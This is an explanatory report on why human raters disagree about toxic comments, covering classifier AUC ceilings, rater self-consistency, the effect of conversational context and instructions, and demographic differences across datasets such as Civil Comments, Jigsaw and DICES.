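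Suppose three equally common comments have "toxic" shares of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 among their primary labels. The oracle scores them 0, 0 and 1, while a second classifier uses the shares themselves as scores. AUC here is the probability that a comment drawn with a toxic label scores higher than one drawn with a non-toxic label, counting ties as half. When the toxic label comes from the 0.4 comment and the non-toxic label from the 0 comment, the oracle scores both comments the same, but the second classifier ranks them correctly. The second classifier's AUC is 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the oracle.

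The difference is larger when most comments are harmless, as they are on news sites. Adding seven more comments with a share of 0 raises the AUC to 0.97 for ranking by share, but only to 0.82 for the oracle. No classifier can do better than ranking by share if its input is only the comment and not the rater's identity. The real ceiling for the Jigsaw data is the AUC of that ranking, which must be higher than 0.73 because contested comments differ in their shares.

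The LSTM's AUC of 0.726 seems to have the same problem. At a threshold of 0.5, the model had a recall of 0.499 and a precision of 0.514 against primary labels. If about one label in ten is toxic, as the oracle's results on raw ratings imply, a yes-or-no output with this recall and precision has an AUC of 0.72 or 0.73. The model's graded scores should do better. The AUC therefore probably fell from 0.973 both because the test replaced majority votes with individual labels and because it discarded the ordering of comments on each side of the threshold.

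Gordon and colleagues respond to the argument about ranking by saying that platforms must eventually decide yes or no. YouTube either removes the advertising from a video or leaves it, and a site either deletes a comment or keeps it. Even if a model outputs a graded score, the person reading it still has to make that choice. On this view, a classifier deserves no credit for correctly ordering two comments that both stay up.

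That is a good reason to evaluate decisions, but accuracy, precision and recall suit that purpose better than AUC, which is meant to evaluate scores before anyone picks a threshold. A yes-or-no classifier also doesn't have to follow the majority. In the ten-comment example, flagging the 0.4 comment as well as the 0.8 comment raises recall from 67% to 100% and AUC from 0.82 to 0.95, although precision falls from 80% to 60%. So the oracle's AUC and recall are not upper limits, even for classifiers that only answer yes or no.

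The study's broader point, which doesn't depend on the 0.73 figure, is that any single decision about a contested comment will contradict some raters' settled opinions, however good the classifier is. In the Stanford HAI article, Gordon says that the remaining choice is whom to make unhappy.

### Self-consistency in other studies

Other researchers have measured how often raters repeat their answers but have not used the results to correct the fractions. In *Consistency is Key* (2023; presented at a workshop in 2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had 16 American crowd workers judge the same 50 comments twice, two weeks apart. The comments were chosen because earlier raters had disagreed on them. When asked whether a comment was offensive, people repeated their own answer 74.4% of the time, while two different people agreed 68.3% of the time. An earlier hate speech study with a similar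 interval and the same recruitment platform found a self-agreement of 74.5%.

In Gordon and colleagues' terms, 74.4% corresponds to an f of 0.15, similar to the 0.18 for the contested Jigsaw comments. The two agreement rates differ by only about 6 points, whereas two firm camps would produce a gap of 46 points. These raters disagreed with themselves about four fifths as often as with each other. For Jigsaw comments with a fraction of 0.6, the ratio is about three fifths, since two random ratings differ 48% of the time and repeated ratings by the same person differ 29% of the time. On both sets of comments, much of the disagreement between people would also occur if one person rated the same comment twice. The offensiveness result is only a rough estimate because it comes from 16 raters and 50 comments.

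Raters tend to answer more consistently when the sample isn't limited to contested comments. In *Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech* (2021), raters with experience of earlier hate speech projects sorted tweets into four classes. When rating the same tweet again, they chose the same class in 88% of 5,981 repeated ratings. Two different raters agreed in 79% of 53,831 comparisons.

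In *ToxiFrench* (2025), the main annotator relabeled 500 French comments and gave the same answer 97–98% of the time, despite marking nearly 10% of them "maybe". Agreement with a second annotator was about 90%. The main annotator's slips can explain only a small part of their disagreement, so the two seem to have applied different standards, unless the second was much less consistent.

A classifier could exceed 90% accuracy on the dataset, although *ToxiFrench* infers from these figures that about 90% is the maximum. A classifier that learns the main annotator's standard could match that person's labels in 97–98% of cases, about as often as the annotator matches their own. Even if the test gave both annotators equal weight, a classifier that always sided with one of them would match half the labels on the disputed 10%, for an overall accuracy of 95%.

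### Limits of asking twice

The formula for f assumes that raters don't remember their first answer. Suppose the true slip rate is 0.20, but half the raters remember their first answer and repeat it. The self-disagreement rate would fall from 32% to 16%, and the formula would give f as 0.09. The correction would then count many slips as settled disagreement.

This is a practical problem because most repeats come soon after the original. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported self-agreement. Over a quarter of these gave too little information to work out the interval between ratings, and most of the others repeated the question in the same session. Two papers compared intervals, and both found that people were less consistent over longer ones.

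A longer interval between ratings makes memory less of a problem but gives people more time to change their minds for good reasons. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied the related task of identifying social influence techniques in text, and had people label the same material before and after a long round of annotation. Average self-agreement was low (alpha = 0.44). Agreement among the experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405, while agreement among the non-experts barely changed. Some of the experts may have changed their answers because they had learned to do the task better, and the formula for f would count those improvements as random slips.

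Two conflicting answers from the same rater also don't show which one is the primary label. Finding out would take more repeats, which are rare, so Gordon and colleagues give every rater in a stratum the same f. Suppose half the raters never slip and the other half slip 30% of the time. The pooled estimate of 0.12 is too high for the steady raters, whose minority opinions the correction may erase, and too low for the unsteady ones.

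A changed answer also isn't enough to tell us why the rater changed it. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, distinguish five sources of problems in labeled data: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. They argue that problems that look alike in the results may need different remedies. A careless click and an ambiguous comment can both make a rater inconsistent, but only the ambiguous comment needs more context or a clearer question.

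Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that comments on which raters disagree with each other but not with themselves are subjective, and that comments on which raters disagree both with each other and with themselves are ambiguous, difficult or badly labeled. To check this, two researchers read the comments and sorted them into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. They often disagreed about the offensive-language comments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across the study's four tasks, the categories they settled on had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement.

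A rater can be consistent and still be wrong. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, label about 60,000 Civil Comments posts twice, and only 2.4% of its decisions changed. But in the full dataset, it flagged 51% of non-toxic comments that used "you" or a similar word at least four times, and 12% of those that used none. For a single human rater, the figures were 10% and 6%. The model was consistently mistaking direct address for toxicity. Repeated ratings would not expose a person who misunderstood the question the same way each time, and the deconvolution would keep that person's mistakes as primary labels.

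A moderator may need the uncorrected share p rather than p*, even if p* is estimated perfectly. Readers usually see a comment once, and a passing reaction can be enough to make them leave the conversation. The uncorrected share is more relevant for predicting how many will leave, provided that readers waver as often as raters do. To estimate how many would stand by their objection, a moderator would do better with p*. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their method, which counts a classifier as wrong whenever it contradicts the primary label, even though someone who wavers between two answers might accept either decision.

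## Experiments and hand-sorted cases: why some comments split raters

Repeated ratings can show that a rater has a settled view of a comment, but not why another rater disagrees. To find out why, some researchers read contested comments one at a time and judge what caused each split. Others vary one thing that raters see, such as the preceding comment or the wording of the question, and measure how much the ratings change.

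*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) identifies three possible sources of disagreement: an imprecise task, a comment that needs more context, and the raters' own attitudes. Context matters, for example, when a comment uses a reclaimed slur, an insult that the people it targeted now use among themselves. Whether the comment is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which raters usually don't know.

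### Sorting disagreements by hand

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, reviewed the literature on toxicity ratings and grouped the causes under four headings:

- Raters differ from each other. A rater may find an insult toxic when it concerns their favorite sports team but not when it concerns the opposing one.
- Comments can be hard to read. A long comment may contain one insulting sentence that a hurried rater misses.
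- Instructions can be unclear. They may not explain how to treat a harsh reply to someone else's abuse.
- Some variation is random, such as a misclick.

The survey doesn't count how often each cause occurs, and its headings overlap. For example, a comment that quotes an insult to criticize it is hard to judge, and the instructions may not cover it either. Experiments can test Zhang and colleagues' prediction that some disagreement should shrink when raters get more context, time or expertise, while differences of opinion should remain.

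*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) counts the causes of rater disagreement over English tweets about covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. Five crowd workers had labeled each tweet offensive or not. A trained linguist then read 2,574 tweets on which the workers had disagreed and chose the most probable cause of each disagreement.

| Most probable cause | 3–2 splits | 4–1 splits | Share of all | Example |
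|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 996 | 703 | 66% | "U r going to jail." |
| Ambiguity | 302 | 201 | 20% | "Who knew a side effect of COVID would be gross incompetence." |
| Missing information | 218 | 142 | 14% | "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" |
| Sloppy annotation | 2 | 10 | 0.5% | "In a singular voice, art across the world", labeled offensive |

"Subjectivity" here covers threats, swearing and divisive topics. For example, some people find a swear word hurtful in any sentence, while others barely notice it. "Ambiguity" is mostly figurative language, such as sarcasm and metaphor. "Missing information" includes pronouns with no clear referent, unfamiliar slang and single messages taken from a longer thread.

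The 66% figure is less reliable than it looks because the linguist worked from the tweets alone, without knowing the workers' reasons. Sandri and colleagues say that personal bias can be inferred when a tweet concerns a divisive topic, but they had chosen tweets about three divisive topics. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) criticizes this approach for treating the rater's identity as something to infer from the text. A second linguist sorted 200 of the tweets and agreed only moderately with the first (Cohen's kappa of 0.59). About 40% of the tweets also had more than one cause, and the table counts only the first. The most common combination was subjectivity with missing information, so some of the 1,699 "subjective" splits might have narrowed if the workers had seen more of the conversation.

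The 0.5% for sloppiness is hard to reconcile with the Civil Comments data, where roughly one rating in eight is a slip. At that rate, about half of all comments rated by five people would receive at least one slip. The tweets came from a project that had screened out careless workers, which explains part of the gap. But a linguist can recognize carelessness only when a label is plainly absurd. A misclick on a sarcastic tweet looks the same as a considered reading of it, so 0.5% is best read as a minimum. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), the study the tweets came from, found that those with low agreement were still useful for training classifiers. The workers therefore can't all have been answering at random, but this finding doesn't show how many slips they made.

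### Asking the annotators themselves

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three annotators read each Reddit comment within its thread. Those who found a toxic implication answered questions about whom it concerned, whether it accused them of bad behavior or wished them harm, and whether it compared them with anyone else. Afterwards, the annotators looked at each other's answers and sorted the differences into five kinds.

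- An *error* is a mistake that an annotator recognized and corrected on a second reading.
- *Orthogonal* answers differ but are all correct. One comment listed police misconduct at a Belgian protest. Two annotators wrote that the police had behaved badly, and the other wrote that they had behaved badly compared with the protesters.
- A *conditional* disagreement follows automatically from an earlier one. If only one annotator sees a comparison, only that annotator can say who the comparison is with.
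- In a *subjective* disagreement, annotators read the comment differently but accept each other's readings as valid. A comment about the Capitol riot could be aimed at the whole Republican Party or only at Trump's far-right supporters.
- A *disjunct* disagreement is one that the annotators couldn't explain in any of these ways. One comment suggested locking up antifa and the Proud Boys, two opposed militant groups, in the same cell. The annotators disagreed about whether it wished harm on both groups, wished it on one, or accused both of bad behavior.

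Because the work was slow, the researchers did it for only 47 English comments. Conditional disagreements were common on some questions, affecting 25 of the 47 comments on the question of who the comparison was with. If we leave those aside and take all the answers about a comment together, the annotators agreed completely on 2 comments. Errors explained every difference on 3 more, and 15 had orthogonal answers but nothing more serious. Another 17 had at least one subjective disagreement but no disjunct one, and the remaining 10 had a disjunct one. So 20 of the 47 comments had no real disagreement left once the annotators had discussed their answers.

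Schouten and colleagues chose comments for which all three annotators had already agreed on whether the comment was toxic. These numbers therefore measure how much raters can disagree about a comment even when they all answer "toxic". Two raters who both answer "toxic" add equally to the fraction even if they think the comment attacks different people.

### Showing or hiding the preceding comment

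"Keep the hell out" sounds hostile, unless it answers the question "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?" Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, use this example to show what raters miss when they can't see the parent comment, the one being replied to. The Civil Comments raters never saw parent comments, so they had to guess what a reply was answering, and even raters with identical standards can disagree if they guess differently.

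Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, tested the effect of context on 250 random comments from Wikipedia talk pages. They used two separate groups of crowd workers, with three people from each group rating every comment. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw its parent comment and the title of the discussion. Without context, 11 comments (4.4%) had a toxic label, and with context, 16 (6.4%) did. Adding context changed 9 labels from non-toxic to toxic and 4 from toxic to non-toxic.

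Some of those 13 changes would probably have happened anyway, since two groups of three raters can reach different majorities on a contested comment even when they see the same thing. The direction is also uncertain, because a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would occur about 27% of the time if each change were equally likely to go either way. However, Pavlopoulos and colleagues do report a statistically significant increase when comparing the two groups as a whole.

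Their larger experiment is stronger evidence. Raters gave 59 toxic labels to 10,000 comments shown without context and 151 to a different 10,000 shown with it. That difference is too large to be explained by which comments were in each set, but the procedure may have contributed to it. In early trials, workers who saw several preceding comments tended to ignore them all, so the researchers showed only the parent comment and also asked whether it was less toxic, more toxic or equally toxic compared with the comment being rated. Making that comparison might itself lead people to notice more toxicity.

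Xenos and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, got the opposite result on news comments. They showed 10,000 random Civil Comments posts, each with its parent comment, to five new raters per post, and compared the fraction who called each post toxic with the original fraction. The fraction fell for 24.3% of the posts, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for 66.1%. The researchers call this consistent with the Wikipedia experiment, but in that experiment raters labeled more comments toxic when they saw the context. When the researchers converted the fractions to yes-or-no labels, 94.7% of the labels stayed the same.

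The raters changed between the two sets of ratings, as well as whether they saw the parent. The new raters were a selected "high accuracy" group on a different platform, and they may have been more lenient. The number of raters also changed, which affects the fractions even if context has no effect. Suppose 5% of people would call a comment toxic with or without the parent. If ten people rate it the first time and five the second, the fraction will fall 31% of the time and rise 21% of the time, because the larger group is more likely to include someone who calls it toxic. Xenos and colleagues give ten as the original number of raters, but Yue and Vance found that most Civil Comments posts had four. A fraction from four raters can equal a fraction from five only if both are 0 or both are 1. The proportion of fractions that changed therefore overstates the effect of seeing the parent.

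Seeing the parent comment can raise or lower the fraction of raters who call a reply toxic, though changes as large as the following two were rare. The fraction rose from about 0.37 to 0.8 for "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" when raters saw that it answered "Oh Don you are soooo predictable". It fell from 0.7 to 0 for a reply accusing someone of bigotry when raters could see that the parent comment had accused newcomers of ruining their own country and coming to do the same again.

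Other experiments don't settle on one direction either:

- *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) had people label about 8,000 tweets both with and without the messages that preceded them. According to *Graphically Speaking* (2025), the share labeled abusive was 18% without those messages and 10% with them.
- Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, had a language model write a harmful and a harmless conversation around each of 2,520 machine-written posts about minorities and women. Adding context moved labels towards "toxic" for posts about Muslims, Black people and women, and away from it for posts about the other five groups. Overall, 40% of posts were toxic both with and without context.

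Context can show that a harmless-looking reply such as "Great argument!" is sarcastic, or that a vicious-looking one is a fair answer to something worse. The average effect of context depends on how many replies of each kind a sample contains and, in *ModelCitizens*, also on the conversations that the model wrote.

Showing raters the parent comment can also change patterns across a whole dataset. Yue and Vance use a ratio to compare replies to toxic comments with replies to non-toxic ones. In the comments that Xenos and colleagues had re-rated, this ratio was 2.48 with the original ratings and 3.36 with ratings from people who had seen the parent. Part of the rise may come from the new raters flagging fewer comments, since Yue and Vance also found that the ratio shrinks when raters' votes are used to flag many more comments.

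More context doesn't remove all disagreement. The *ToxiREX* annotators always had the thread in front of them, but their Fleiss's kappa (read on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha) on whether an English comment might be toxic was still only 0.35. Discussion doesn't always resolve disagreement either. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators were unanimous on 66% of speech samples at first and then discussed some of the difficult ones. They never agreed about a Spanish sample containing the word "monstruo" (monster), because nobody could tell what the speaker was calling a monster.

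### Telling raters about the author's dialect

A comment's author is also part of its context. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect in which some words that other Americans find rude are ordinary or friendly. In two widely used datasets, tweets that appeared to be in this dialect were more likely to be labeled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" (0.35).

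To test whether raters were misreading the dialect, Sap and colleagues showed 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its probable dialect, which a program had estimated from the words, and instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third was asked to consider the author's probable race. Five workers in each group answered two questions about every tweet: whether it was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. "No" counted as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

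The results for tweets in African American English were:

| Information given | Offensive to anyone: "yes" | Mean | Offensive to you: "yes" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 0.55 | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Probable dialect | 33.1% | 0.44 | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| Probable race | 30.1% | 0.44 | 18.0% | 0.25 |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of how offensive the tweets would be to anyone, but only the prompt about race significantly affected ratings of how offensive they were to the rater. The tweets were identical throughout, so some of the original "offensive" answers depended on what workers had assumed about the author.

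The experiment doesn't show that the lower ratings are the correct ones. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that wanting not to seem prejudiced could have influenced the workers' answers. The program's guess about the dialect could also be wrong, and many people who use the dialect are not African American. Dataset builders can reasonably make the opposite choice. The annotators of the speech samples, for example, were told not to infer who was speaking, so they couldn't tell whether one speaker was using a racial slur as an insult or in its reclaimed sense.

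The wording of the question affected ratings more than information about the author did. Among workers who saw only the tweet, changing "you" to "anyone" in the question raised the mean from 0.33 to 0.55, twice as much as either prompt changed it on the "anyone" question. People who use the dataset need to know which question the raters answered.

### Asking for an opinion or enforcing a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of instructions for raters. *Descriptive* instructions ask raters for their own opinions, as a survey does. *Prescriptive* instructions ask them to apply someone else's rule, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying public opinion needs descriptive instructions, while a platform training a classifier to enforce its own policy needs prescriptive ones. Such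 policies can be long, as with the 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators used.

In the accompanying experiment, 60 people, randomly assigned to three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third made the same decision with only a short definition.

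| Instructions | Average agreement between two raters | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

If the disagreement were spread evenly over the tweets, 73.9% agreement would mean about three dissenters among the 20 raters of each tweet, and 93.7% would mean fewer than one. Raters who followed the guidelines gave the less common answer nearly as often as the opinion group did, but they agreed much more on which tweets should get it. The two measures of agreement imply that this answer made up about 17% of all answers in the guidelines group and 20% in the opinion group, so the guidelines didn't raise agreement by making raters give nearly every tweet the same answer.

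The group with the short definition is the most relevant to existing toxicity datasets. Its members agreed no more than the people who gave their own opinions, and the tweets that split one group didn't differ systematically from those that split the other. Apparently, people given only a sentence or two of definition still applied their own standards. The Civil Comments raters also had a brief definition, so their fractions probably reflect a good deal of personal opinion. It's less clear whether this is true of the Wikipedia raters, because they had to pass test questions that enforced a rule to some extent. Röttger and colleagues argue that datasets that neither invite opinions nor exclude them are poorly suited both to capturing raters' opinions and to applying a single rule.

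The same fraction means different things depending on the instructions raters were given. Suppose three of ten raters call a comment hateful. If all ten were applying detailed guidelines, either some of them made a mistake or the guidelines don't clearly cover the comment, and the dataset's builders can correct the mistakes or rewrite the guidelines. If the raters were giving their own opinions, the three may disagree with the other seven, and there is nothing to correct. Raters giving opinions also make mistakes, but the fraction alone can't distinguish those from differences of opinion.

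High agreement under a rule is not evidence that the rule is good, because twenty raters can consistently apply a definition that most readers would reject. Guidelines also don't eliminate opinion, because no set of rules covers every case and raters use their own judgment for the rest.

Raters also seem to agree more when the question is more concrete. Dutta and colleagues had two small pools of specialists in subjective rating tasks judge the same 50 comments. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.27 in one pool and 0.40 in the other, compared with 0.59 and 0.81 for profanity, which people can check for without relying much on their own feelings. When raters were asked whether the comment would make them want to leave the discussion, which is the core of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, alpha was only 0.28 and 0.20. These values are rough because there were only ten raters and 50 comments,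 and alpha also depends on how common each answer is. Still, they suggest that hiring experienced raters won't produce agreement if the question is about personal reactions.

### When the cause is unknown

Suppose three comments have the same label in a dataset, 0.5, because half the raters called each one toxic. The first is a sharp reply to a parent comment the raters never saw. Showing them the parent comment might move the fraction close to 0 or 1. The second quotes someone else's insult, and the instructions don't mention quotations. Adding a line about them could have the same effect. The third is a joke containing a swear word that some people find offensive. Neither change would affect its fraction much, because the raters already understand the joke and simply disagree about swearing.

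Whatever the cause of a middling fraction, more raters from the same pool will probably split too if they see the same text and answer the same question, although an estimate from four raters is very imprecise. The fraction doesn't show whether raters would still split if they had more context or clearer instructions.

A moderator who uses rater fractions or a classifier trained on them can usually open the thread and may know the author's history. The Civil Comments raters had neither, so a score of 0.5 may reflect only their uncertainty about facts the moderator can see.

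Dataset builders could record more about why raters disagree while the rating is being done. Dutta and colleagues asked their specialists to explain each judgment in writing. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most projects never record which guideline a rater relied on, and proposes storing it with the label. If two raters cite the same guideline but disagree, its wording may need revising. If they cite different guidelines, the builders may need to decide which one takes priority.

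## Surveys and chosen rater groups: how the answer depends on who is asked

Even when raters see the whole thread and have clear instructions, the fraction depends on which people a company hires. Suppose 70% of one group would call a comment toxic, but only 20% of everyone else would. If the group makes up a share w of the rater pool, the share of the whole pool who would say "toxic" is

p = 0.7w + 0.2(1 − w)

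For the same comment, p is 0.25 in a pool with 10% of its raters from the group and 0.45 in an evenly divided pool. With four raters picked at random, the "at least half" rule would label the comment toxic 26% of the time using the 10% pool and 61% using the even pool.

Averaged over a whole dataset, real groups differ much less than this, but researchers have found gaps this wide on individual comments.

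### Who says "toxic" more often

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) surveyed 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon's crowd-work platform, Mechanical Turk. Each survey showed 20 comments from a collection of 107,620, taken from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-step scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". That is about 31 ratings per person, so some people presumably took the survey more than once.

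All five raters gave the same answer on only 15% of comments. Ordinary comments would show less disagreement, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately took half of theirs from borderline material that Perspective had scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Their measure also counts it as disagreement when one rater answers "slightly toxic" and another "moderately toxic". About 7.5% of comments received ratings near both ends of the scale.

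The researchers counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or above as toxic. They then estimated how much each rater characteristic changed the odds of a toxic rating, holding the other characteristics constant. The odds are the chance of a toxic rating divided by the chance of a non-toxic one. The last column below converts their odds ratios into percentages, assuming that the comparison group rates 30% of comments as toxic.

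| Participant | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share called toxic, if 30% for the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Advanced degree | High school only | 1.37 | 37% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
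| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

Men and women didn't differ significantly, and neither did conservatives and liberals. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have been targets empathize with other targets, while people who often see abuse get used to it, but their survey doesn't test either explanation. Participants answered the questions about their own experiences after rating the comments, and the rating may have affected what they remembered as toxic.

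Ratings also varied with attitudes to moderation. People who held the sender of a toxic comment most responsible for dealing with it had lower odds of calling comments toxic than people who put the responsibility on bystanders (odds ratio 0.62). Participants didn't always object to seeing toxic comments. They said they would personally not want to see 37% of the comments rated at least slightly toxic.

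Other surveys found different effects for the same characteristics. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), which used ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, also found no significant difference between men and women. However, Black participants gave higher ratings than every other racial group, and people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people. Kumar and colleagues found no such rise among older people. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* reports that women gave lower toxicity ratings than men on average in the Wikipedia data. These results differ partly because the surveys used different comments.

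### Different comments divide different people

Some of the researchers who ran the dialect experiment later studied raters' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 American crowd workers rated 15 posts and then filled in questionnaires about their attitudes. Five posts were hostile to Black people without swearing ("Where is white history month?"), five were in African American English, and five, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swear words but attacked nobody.

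The table gives correlations between these attitudes and how offensive people found the posts. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Rater's attitude | Posts hostile to Black people | Posts with swear words |
|---|---|---|
| Denies racial inequality or resents minorities | −0.51 | – |
| Believes hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – |
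| Believes offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.39 | – |
| Politically conservative | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Holds traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Believes there is one correct English | −0.15 | 0.11 |

Conservatives were more tolerant than liberals of the posts hostile to Black people and less tolerant of swearing, so neither group was stricter about both. The Rasch model can't represent this kind of disagreement. The pattern could also explain why conservatives and liberals had almost the same odds of rating a comment toxic in Kumar and colleagues' survey, since opposite differences can cancel out in a mixture of comments.

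The correlation of −0.51 is large partly because the questionnaire and the ratings measure similar things. Someone who denies that racial inequality exists is unlikely to object to a post whose writer asks why there is no white history month. The researchers also picked the 15 posts to be clear examples of each type. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six ratings per post. The relationships for posts hostile to Black people were in the same direction, but fewer were statistically significant.

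In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal and colleagues compared three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control pool as neither. A recruitment company formed the pools after a screening test. The test left out ambiguous questions about either group to avoid teaching raters the "correct" answer. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 Civil Comments posts, most of which mentioned one of these groups.

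On average, the pools' toxicity ratings hardly differed. The LGBTQ pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were about 4% higher than the control pool's, which would raise a share of 30% to 31%. The African American pool didn't differ significantly from the control pool on toxicity. Differences were larger when raters judged whether a comment was a threat, with odds 22% higher in the LGBTQ pool and 40% higher in the African American pool than in the control pool.

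These averages hide differences on individual comments. On about 12% of comments, a specialized pool's mean score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-step toxicity scale. The differences went in both directions about equally often, so they nearly cancel out in the average.

One comment sarcastically said that a man who shot two police officers would be called mentally ill rather than a terrorist because he was white. All five control raters called it toxic, but no African American raters did. Another comment pointed out that a news story had omitted the race of a Black killer and his white victims, and all five African American raters but no control raters called it toxic. Four of five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, while no LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters called it toxic to describe homosexuality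 as a deviation from normal behavior, as one comment did, but no control raters agreed.

In these examples, control raters sometimes reacted to the mention of a group even when the writer was defending that group, and they missed hostility expressed in polite language. The examples come from the 100 comments with the largest differences, so they illustrate possible disagreements but don't show how common they are.

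### Separating group differences from chance

The mean scores of two groups of five raters will often differ even if both groups come from the same pool. If individual scores for a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the two means will be at least a point apart more than 10% of the time. Some of the 12% is therefore due to chance. A second control pool would have shown how much, but the study had only one.

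Goyal and colleagues report that 71% of the comments with large differences between pools mention an identity, compared with about 50% of those on which the pools' means were identical. They take this as evidence that specialized pools matter most for comments that mention an identity. But two thirds of the dataset was chosen for mentioning one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly above the overall rate. Comments about race and sexuality may also divide raters within every pool, which would make large differences between pools more likely to arise by chance.

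The same problem affects *ModelCitizens*, the 2025 dataset of posts about minorities and women. For each post, Suvarna and colleagues collected three ratings from members of the group it concerned and three from other people, from 828 American raters in total. The two sets gave different labels to 27.5% of posts. For comparison, two random groups of three from a single pool with a p of 0.3 would reach different majorities 34% of the time.

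Chance is less likely to explain the direction of the differences, which were statistically significant overall. Raters outside the targeted group gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asians. Relying on members of the targeted group therefore doesn't always produce higher toxicity ratings.

More ratings per item make group comparisons less noisy. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and kept the ratings of 104 after removing careless raters. They recruited similar numbers from several ethnic and age groups. Each of the 990 conversations in a second set has 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India. Safety is broader than toxicity, since it includes misinformation and dangerous advice, but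 comparing rater groups poses the same statistical problem.

Black and white raters differed over one of the conversations, in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 raters (59%) called this unsafe, including 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters. There were only 23 Black and 25 white raters, so the difference of 34 percentage points has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points.

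Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or ethnicity alone, but they did find differences for combinations of characteristics. For example, South Asian women reported more safety problems than white raters, while East Asian women reported fewer. These estimates are based on few people, since the researchers' East Asian category includes only 24 raters, men and women combined.

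*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reanalyzed four datasets, including DICES and the ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected. It measured how much splitting raters into groups reduced the polarization of their answers, rather than comparing the groups' averages. Gender and race consistently accounted for some polarization, and the differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as very religious and irreligious raters. The gender result is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' finding that men and women had similar averages, because the averages can match when women object to one comment and men to another.

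The reanalysis also found that many splits can't be traced to any group when there are only five or six raters. For each comment in the smaller datasets, it tested every possible subgroup of at least three raters. On some comments, every subgroup was polarized, so no division of those raters could explain the split.

### The spread within groups

Two groups can have different average ratings even when most of their members' ratings are similar. In Sap and colleagues' study, Black raters gave the posts hostile to Black people an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. If ratings in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the curves overlap by 88%, and a random Black rater gives a higher rating than a random white rater 58% of the time. Race accounts for about 1% of the variation in these ratings, while the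 attitude that correlates with them at −0.51 accounts for 26%.

Much disagreement remains within groups even when the gap between them is large. In the example with shares of 70% and 20%, two random members of the first group disagree 42% of the time, two random people from outside it disagree 32% of the time, and two random people from the evenly mixed pool disagree 49.5% of the time. Group membership therefore explains only about a quarter of the variation in the answers.

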